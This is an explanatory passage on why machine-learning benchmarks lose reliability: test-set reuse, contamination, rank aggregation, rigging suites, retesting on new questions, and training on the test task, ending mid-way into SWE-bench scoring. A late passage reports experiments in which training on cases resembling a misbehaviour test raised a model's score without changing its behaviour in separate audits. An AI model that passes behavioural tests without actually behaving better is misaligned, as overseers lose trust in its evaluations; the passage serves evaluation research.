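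Entrants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. To avoid this, Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each entrant.

Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues developed a more general tool, the reusable holdout. Researchers can use the training set freely but can reach the test set only through a program. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one such program, Thresholdout, which calculates a model's accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has probably overfitted,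 and the program returns the test figure with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone's record. It ensures that changing a single test item would hardly affect the answers, so nobody can use them to fit a model to particular items. This protection weakens only gradually with each question, even if the questions depend on previous answers. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of test items. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) puts the worst-case error at roughly k^(1/4)/√n for k uses of n items. For 1,000 uses of 10,000 items,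 this is about 6 points, ignoring constant factors, compared with 32 for ordinary score reporting.

Both methods require an organiser who controls every use of the test set. Many language-model benchmarks publish their questions and answers, so a developer can score a model privately a thousand times and announce only the last result. Contamination, where the training text contains the answers, defeats both methods more directly, because the model is not independent of the test items even before its first submission is scored.

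### Why ordinary research does less damage

Most organisers never adopted these tools, but *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Blum and Hardt's explanation, one of several possible, is that researchers who ignore small changes in score and build only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

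Another explanation is that competing models make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with an expected 62% for models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly.

If two models fail on the same images, a test set that happens to be unusually easy raises both their scores. Testing the second model then adds little to the chance that at least one score is badly wrong, so the union bound, which adds the chances for each model, overstates the risk. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raised the number that can safely be tested on ImageNet about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that errors on the rest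 are unrelated, the number rises to about 100 million.

Those figures apply to models fixed in advance. For adaptive reuse, Mania and colleagues proved that similarity also helps, provided that it holds across all the models a researcher might have submitted, which is much harder to check. As partial evidence, they found that the designs in an automated search for neural networks agreed on about 97.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Similarity does not rule out progress, since two models that agree on 85% of items can still differ by 15 points in accuracy. But if models are similar because everyone starts from the current best system, as in Recht's comparison of research to a distributed search, the test set stays reliable for longer while the field may miss a better solution elsewhere. Mania and colleagues left open whether the pattern extends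 beyond image classification.

Inflating a score is also harder when each item has more possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes/no item, but rules out only one option on an item with 1,000 categories. Feldman and colleagues proved that on a test of n items with m categories each, a moderate number of submissions, k, can inflate a score by at most about √(k/(nm)), apart from logarithmic factors. An entrant therefore needs at least m times as many submissions to inflate a score by the same amount. Their own attacks did not reach this limit, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible.

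An entrant with a good model can rule out most categories before using the leaderboard. In their strongest attack on ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues used the leaderboard only to choose among an existing model's top few guesses for each image. With 5,000 submissions against 50,000 images, they inflated the score by about 3 points, whereas the random-guess attack gains 10 points at the same ratio of submissions to items. A four-option exam for language models is much less protected against such attacks than ImageNet, particularly if a model can usually eliminate two of the options.

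### Tests rebuilt around models' failures

Some organisers try to keep a benchmark difficult by changing it continually. Annotators find items the current model gets wrong and add them to the dataset, and developers then train a new model on the enlarged dataset. The organisers hope each round will remove more weaknesses. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* whether this process must keep producing better models.

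The analysis generously assumes that developers can always reduce the error rate on the current dataset to some small value ε, and that annotators can find every kind of item on which a model fails. Suppose ε is 1%. The first model fails on 1% of items, and these failures make up half of the next dataset. The second model may fail on 1% of that dataset, so it can fail on at most 2% of the first model's failures. Both models therefore fail on at most 0.02% of all items. After a third round, a majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them fail. Similar reasoning limits this to about 0.11% of items. In general, three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

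More rounds may not reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds there are cases in which the combined model's error stays at order ε². Each added set of failures dilutes the earlier material, so a model that is right on 99% of the mixture may fix old failures but make as many new errors on items that previous models handled correctly.

Wrong labels add to the problem because no model can reliably match a label that an annotator chose at random. A search for items that models get wrong therefore keeps finding items with such labels. If the rate of random labels exceeds the developers' error rate, these items can become a substantial part of the dataset, and models trained on it may get worse at ordinary items.

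A layered design does better. The organisers run the three-round process, collect the combined model's failures, and repeat the whole procedure twice more. These nine rounds reduce the error to order ε³, although one might have hoped for ε⁴. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10 images and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They kept only items that a reference model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still levelled off above zero in 100 simulated runs on the images and 50 on the sentences.

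The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular project may do better. It also concerns whether the collected data lead to better models, not whether fresh items give a fair measurement. It therefore doesn't count against the practice at CASP, the protein contest, where the organisers renew the test with newly determined structures whether or not existing systems would fail on them.

### Combining tasks as an election

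Many language model leaderboards rank systems on a suite of tasks, which requires a rule for combining the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average the scores. Others use only each task's ranking, commonly through mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks.

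Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. With no other models, A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. The organisers then add two weaker models, C and D. The models rank A, B, C, D on the first two tasks and B, C, D, A on the third.

| Model | Rivals beaten, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |
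| C | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.44 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.11 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. The new entrants pushed A into last place on the one task where it loses to B, while B stayed near the top on all three.

A better formula cannot remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. In their version, the rule should work for any combination of task rankings, no single task should dictate the overall ranking, a model that beats another on every task should rank above it, and the order of two models should depend only on how those two compare on each task. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule based on rankings can satisfy all four conditions.

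Averaging the scores lets organisers add C and D without changing the order of A and B, but it makes the result depend on the scale of each task's scores. If scores run from 20% to 90% on one task and from 85% to 88% on another, the first task practically decides the order.

Zhang and Hardt measured how serious these problems are in 18 existing suites. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings vary as much as random ones. To measure stability, they looked for changes that should not matter but would disturb the final ranking as much as possible. For suites based on rankings, they added weaker models. For suites based on averages, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which moves every model's score towards the score for guessing. The models' expected order on the task stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink,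 so the task has less influence on the average.

More diverse suites were less stable. GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst change reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96 across the suites that average scores and 0.61 across those based on rankings, where missing scores made diversity harder to estimate.

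These are again worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a task's labels. Even when at least half the labels had to stay intact, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45% of the table's length. Nobody would corrupt labels on purpose, but choosing which tasks to include or how difficult to make them changes their influence in a similar way. These choices hardly matter if the tasks rank models similarly, but if the rankings differ, the overall ranking largely depends on how much each task counts. A user who needs a model for mathematics would then do better to look at the mathematics score.

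### How many tasks a developer must train on

The election analogy also gives a way to measure how easily a developer could rig a suite. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare training on a task's test data to bribing a voter. They assume that the model gets a perfect score on every task it is trained on and that its other scores stay the same. They then calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place.

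They applied this to two suites. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they used published results for 22 models. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, they used 24 of the tasks, with results for 4,507 models. The table gives the number for the median model.

| How the suite combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
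| Median score | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Average scores are easy to rig because a large gain on a few weak tasks counts in full. Mean win rate makes this harder, since a developer who has overtaken every rival on a task gains nothing from a higher score there and has to improve on other tasks. But under mean win rate, the presence of C and D also put B ahead of A. HELM, a public project for evaluating language models, used mean win rate before switching to average scores for a new suite in 2025, partly because the ranking depended on which models took part. Organisers who use mean win rate to make rigging harder therefore have to accept that new models can change the order of existing ones.

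The medians also understate the risk of rigging near the top of the rankings, where the temptation is greatest. On MMLU, training on five or fewer subjects would be enough to move 14% of the models into first place under average scores and 5% under mean win rate, although these percentages are very uncertain because there are only 22 models. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard in general under mean win rate, but this offers little protection, since Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both suites with standard software.

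The calculation's assumptions favour the developer in one respect, because leaked test data may raise a score only partly and may lower scores on other tasks. In another respect, they may make the suites look harder to game than they are. The calculation assumes that a developer must target each task separately, but one who trains on a large collection of exam questions may improve in dozens of subjects at once without using any of the test data.

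### Goodhart's law

Critics of leaderboards often sum up such problems with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) describes the law this way: a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it to steer behaviour. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists it among the standing objections to benchmarking. Taken literally, the law would imply that competition on a benchmark eventually makes the score worthless, but it does not predict how quickly or by what route.

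David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a score can fail to advance people's actual goal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call the score a proxy for that goal.

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If 1,000 models with unrelated errors are all truly 80% accurate, the best of them will score about 81.3% on a test of 10,000 items.
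- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes systems into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Cutting word errors from 30% to 10% makes a transcript much more useful, but a cut from 3% to 2% may only bring the spelling closer to the reference.
- **Causal:** the people using the measure break the relationship by acting on it. A laboratory might notice that its better models also format their answers neatly and train the next one on formatting, which raises the score without improving the reasoning.
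- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the measure, as the entrant with 1,000 random guesses does.

The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection partly applies here, because selection for luck happens in any contest, even if nobody responds to the scores. For models fixed in advance, the union bound limits the effect to a couple of points.

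Worst-case theory is useful for analysing luck and information leaked through scores, because both depend on quantities organisers can count, such as items and submissions. It is much less useful for the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law. The holdout bounds apply only to further items from the same source, so they cannot show whether a speech recogniser tested on audiobooks would work in a hospital, or whether a judging model favours qualities that readers do not want.

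A worst-case bound also cannot show how inaccurate a particular leaderboard has become. For 1,000 adaptive submissions on 10,000 items, the bound allows an error of tens of points, but the actual error may be close to zero if the researchers were careful or their models were alike. The bound does not apply to a contaminated language model, whose error may be large after one submission. To measure the actual error, someone has to write new questions and test the same models on them.

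## Experiments that retest models on new questions or after equal preparation

The most direct way to check a heavily used test set is to build a second one by the same method and run the old systems on both. Researchers did this on a large scale in 2019 with image classifiers that had all learned from the same photographs. Scores fell on the new test set, but the models' ranking barely changed. Language models learn from whatever text their developers collect, and experiments have found that their ranking can change as well as their scores.

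### New photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, kept to a similar upload period, and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each category. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team labelled the images, as students had done for the original set. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000.

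All the models did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Under the ImageNet contest's rule of five guesses per picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these single-guess ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
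|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be all the images that the old and new collection procedures could have produced. Then, writing L for a model's error rate:

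L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The term L(S) − L(D) is the effect of adaptive reuse of the test set, L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of collecting slightly different images, and L(D′) − L(S′) is the effect of chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new images, chance shifts the result by about one percentage point in either direction.

Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, although reuse should have hurt them most because their designers had spent more years tuning on the original images. On ImageNet, the results lie close to the line new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2, so a model that was one point better on the original images was 1.1 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a one-point lead grew to 1.7 points. This is good evidence that years of competition had produced real improvement, although it doesn't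 rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount.

The remaining explanation is the images themselves. At least ten workers had judged each candidate photograph, so the team knew what share of them thought it showed the category. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool and removed wrong labels by hand. The version that best matched the workers' agreement on the original images lowered scores by 11.8 points on average. A version limited to pictures accepted by at least 70% of workers lowered them by 3.2 points, and a version with the most widely accepted pictures raised them by 2.1. Changing how worker agreement was used to select pictures, a detail few leaderboard readers would think to ask about, therefore shifted average scores by 14 points, about the range that separated almost all the neural networks developed after AlexNet.

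Shirali and Hardt reach a compatible explanation with a different experiment in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They recreated ImageNet by selecting web pictures using only their captions, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new version. ImageNet's builders had people look at the pictures, which favoured simple, stereotypical views of each object, whereas a caption search cannot select for how the object looks.

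Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how harder images can lower every score and leave the order alone. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a single skill level s. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and a classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test is:

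accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

With σ = 1, two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1 score 85.6% and 76.0% on a test with average difficulty 0. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. The better classifier loses fewer points, as on the real test sets, and the two can never switch ranks in this model because one number determines how each does on any test. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Assuming a single skill level is fairly natural when every system was trained on the same 1.2 million photographs.

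Even for image classifiers, the rankings were less reliable at the top. NASNet originally scored 0.4 points below PNASNet but overtook it when retested. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabeled the original ImageNet pictures more carefully. Old scores predicted new ones well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did.

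### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A second collection of images can never match the first exactly, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reusing a test set. Kaggle contests usually avoid this problem because the organisers draw two test sets at random from one pool. Like the Netflix Prize, they use one set for the public leaderboard and a private one to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the scores on the two sets in 120 contests, most of which had well over a thousand submissions.

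The largest of the contests scored by plain accuracy received 35,247 submissions against about 249,000 public items. The worst-case quantity √(k/n), for k adaptive submissions and n public items, is then about 38 percentage points, but the public and private scores were nearly the same, even for the top tenth of submissions. In two of the other large contests, the scores of the top tenth differed by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of them. The contests with large gaps had visible defects, such as a public test set of 90 items, brain recordings from only seven people, or a split that was not really random. A stricter statistical test showed more small gaps than chance would produce, mostly among the best submissions, so reuse may have inflated some scores slightly.

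The Kaggle study compared scores and deliberately left out changes of rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores can swap many places through luck alone. It found that scores held up after thousands of submissions when the private items came from the same pool. On ImageNet, scores fell when a new group of people followed the same instructions to build a new test set, but the ranking of the models held.

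### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked how different a dataset could be from ImageNet while model designs still ranked in the same order on it. They kept ImageNet's size, 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, and changed nearly everything else. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, whereas ImageNot's categories are unrelated nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A neural network trained to tell the two datasets apart succeeded 97% of the time.

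Recht and colleagues had tested models trained on ImageNet, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt took nine influential designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each one from scratch on ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design scoring about one and a half times AlexNet's accuracy on both datasets. Because Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, they fixed the amount of tuning for every design in advance so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank.

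The nine designs were milestones spread over a decade, which makes them easier to rank than nine entries from one season. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not fully hold on some smaller, older image collections, although the correlation was strong. All nine designs also came from researchers in a field organised around ImageNet. The experiment is evidence that the same designs would have won a contest on ImageNot, but it cannot show that people competing on it would have invented them. It therefore doesn't settle Donoho's suspicion that another design could have taken AlexNet's place.

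In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from these studies that rankings, not absolute scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The evidence supports him for image classifiers. An engineer could use a clear difference in rank to choose between two designs, but a hospital could not rely on the published score to predict whether a classifier would be right 90% of the time on its own images. However, the classifiers in these experiments all learned from the same training set, whereas language models now learn from different ones.

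### New school-mathematics problems

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic to solve. By 2024 the best models scored above 95%, but the problems had been online for years, so a high score could mean that a model could do arithmetic or that it had seen the answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

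Human writers produced the new problems without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K examples of the required difficulty. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if the answers disagreed. It then checked whether the sets matched:

- Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
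- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K appeared, did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points. Nearly every model in the Phi family and in the French company Mistral's family did better on the old problems than on the new ones. The leading models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing, and the Claude models did slightly better on the new set. With 1,205 problems, chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not a drop of 8 points or a pattern across a whole family.

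On ImageNet, every model's score had fallen by a similar amount, as harder images would cause. Here only some models' scores fell, which can change a ranking. Zhang, Da and colleagues also tested some little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

Memorised answers explain only part of the drop in scores on new questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. The correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model assigned the lowest and highest probabilities, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Another model had one of the largest drops but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Llemma, whose training data is public, had trained on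 a few of the test problems, but its score barely dropped. Developers could also have raised their GSM8K scores by training on similar problems, or by saving many versions of a model and releasing the one that did best on the benchmark.

A model whose score does not drop on new questions may still have trained on leaked ones. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company had protected only that model from leaked questions, and think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. The weaker models could reason too, since Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns).

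### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for an exam without showing it any of the exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly describes a systematic method. A program scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and by default the developers keep only the top 10% of the text. Screening for leaked questions does not prevent this kind of preparation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from public benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. Such a comparison can find a copied problem but may leave in many original problems of the same type.

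Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of preparation matters. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no declared further training to follow instructions. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 70 billion. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into the main training text, so the team compared models trained before and after November 2023. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

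A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly, including some that had scored at the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little and lost their lead.

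| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Results on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, help distinguish the effect of preparation from that of leaked answers. The usual scoring program for these tests checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of lettered options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they did when the team presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the team removed the letters. A model that had memorised the answers should have done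 well in both formats, so the newer models were mostly better at taking multiple-choice tests.

Models from different years differ in many ways, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, using only older models and fine-tuning one copy of each. The fine-tuned copies outscored the unmodified ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as newer models outscore older ones. When the team then fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

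Equal preparation changed several familiar conclusions. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had appeared better at every size than Meta's Llama 2 and the research models called Pythia, but after the same preparation, the scores of all three families followed similar curves. The best score for a given amount of computing had appeared to improve since November 2023, but that improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in smaller ones. After training on 64,000 example questions, models needed about one twenty-third as much computing power as before to start beating guessing on MMLU.

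Developers still made progress. The comparison holds computing power constant, and a newer model trained with more of it still scores higher. Developers have also used their computing budgets to train smaller models on more text, so that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters closely matched a Llama 2 model with 70 billion and is much cheaper to run. Calling the adjustment a correction is also questionable. Someone who works through 600,000 mathematics problems learns mathematics, and the older models may have acquired a real ability that the newer ones already had. The 19-point lead is misleading for a researcher asking which training method is better, but much of it may be real for a customer who wants arithmetic done.

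### Rankings before and after equal preparation

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then scored the resulting 1,464 models on the test questions.

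They measured agreement between two rankings of the same models with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have a τ of −1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
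| All pairs of the 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Nine tests of language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, a factual quiz, against the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

If there are no ties, an average of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and an average of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before equal preparation, two mathematics benchmarks agreed little better than two benchmarks picked at random. This is the most troubling figure for ordinary leaderboards because it weakens the common advice that, since rankings differ between subjects, users should look up the ranking for their own.

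Fine-tuning might produce this agreement artificially by making all models alike. To check, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured how well each model predicted encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025. These texts appeared after the release of every model in the study, so no model could have memorised them. For base models, the ranking on this task before any fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Equal preparation therefore seems to reveal a difference that already existed. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

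That difference may be largely one of scale. After equal preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it rose with the computing power used to train the model. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so it is not surprising that large models beat tiny ones on many tests. It is unknown whether rankings would be as consistent across tests for the strongest models of 2026, which are far larger and closer together. The team also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, including some on which too many models failed to improve, so the average describes tasks on which this kind of preparation works.

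Many newer benchmarks come without training questions, which makes it harder to fine-tune models on worked examples before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses a form of reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts to a reward signal, that needs no separate training set. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, into closer agreement and did not change rankings that already agreed.

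### The model as shipped

One objection to comparing models after equal preparation is that people who use a chat service get the model as the company released it, and benefit if the company prepared it better for answering questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this, and recommend ordinary scores for judging whether a model is ready to use and adjusted scores for judging what it could become. They add that developers often adapt a model before using it, and that no benchmark matches a particular application exactly, so a ranking that carries over to other tasks is useful even to someone choosing a model for one task.

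Whether the adjusted or the ordinary ranking is more useful depends on who is choosing a model. A company that will train an open model on its own legal documents should want the adjusted ranking. A customer of a commercial service usually cannot adapt the model much, and some providers do not make fine-tuning easy, which also keeps their models out of these experiments. The ordinary ranking may suit that customer better, but only to the extent that preparation for the benchmark also helps with the customer's work. For example, skill at multiple-choice questions is of little use to a customer who will never give the model a list of options.

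Preparing a model for a test is especially likely to mislead when the test is meant to show how the model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older versions of its model Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training that looked less like the test carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, and training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped.

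Giving every model the same practice works poorly for behavioural tests. Practice before a mathematics test can bring out an ability that the examiner wants to compare. But a test of misbehaviour is meant to show what a model will do in situations that nobody rehearsed, and practice on similar cases can raise the score without changing that behaviour. It is safer to compare models with an audit whose cases look quite different from the training material.

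### Private and refreshed questions

Keeping questions private is the simplest protection against memorised answers, but it takes a lot of work. Zhang, Da and colleagues collected 2,108 draft problems to get their final 1,205. The questions also don't stay fully private, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. The team thought companies do not usually train on such material, but kept some extra problems back in case the others leaked.

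Secrecy also removes part of what made the common task method credible, because outsiders cannot rerun the test or look for wrong answers in the key and have to trust whoever holds the questions. Developers also cannot search their own training data for copies of questions they have never seen. As a compromise, GSM1k's creators published their evaluation code and promised to release the problems once three open models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. This approach keeps the questions secret while they are useful and lets critics inspect them afterwards, although errors found then come too late for anyone who has already relied on the scores.

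Organisers can instead replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones. Only models whose training ended before a question appeared are certain not to have trained on it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* already screens its training tasks against the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly school contest that language model developers use as a benchmark.

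Refreshing a test also makes progress harder to track, since a lower score may only mean that the new questions are more difficult. On ImageNet, changing how strictly workers had to agree moved scores by 14 points with no change in the models. Organisers can correct for this by running old models on each new edition, as long as those models remain available. An easier precaution is to collect one large pool at the start, split it at random and hide part of it for several years. The hidden and public parts then differ in difficulty only by chance, so lower scores on the hidden part would point to reuse or leaked answers. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

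None of these measures removes the advantage of training on the test task. If someone replaced all 14,042 MMLU questions with new ones in the same format, the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would probably keep most of their 7-point lead, because it came from familiarity with lettered options. Changing the format without notice would reduce that advantage, but only until developers trained on the new format.

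## Audits of test questions and scoring programs

Retesting a model on new questions can expose memorised answers, but it still depends on the scoring program to mark right answers as correct. Auditors who have read the questions and scoring code of language model benchmarks have found many cases where the program marks right answers wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a test of whether models can repair real software. AI companies quoted scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, in their product launches until OpenAI, which had created that version, concluded that it no longer worked.

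### How SWE-bench scores a repair

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's developers had already resolved the issue, so their own change serves as the reference solution. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to edit the code. It never sees the tests. The scoring program then runs two groups of tests on the edited code:

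- tests that failed before the developers' change and passed after it, which check that the model has fixed the issue
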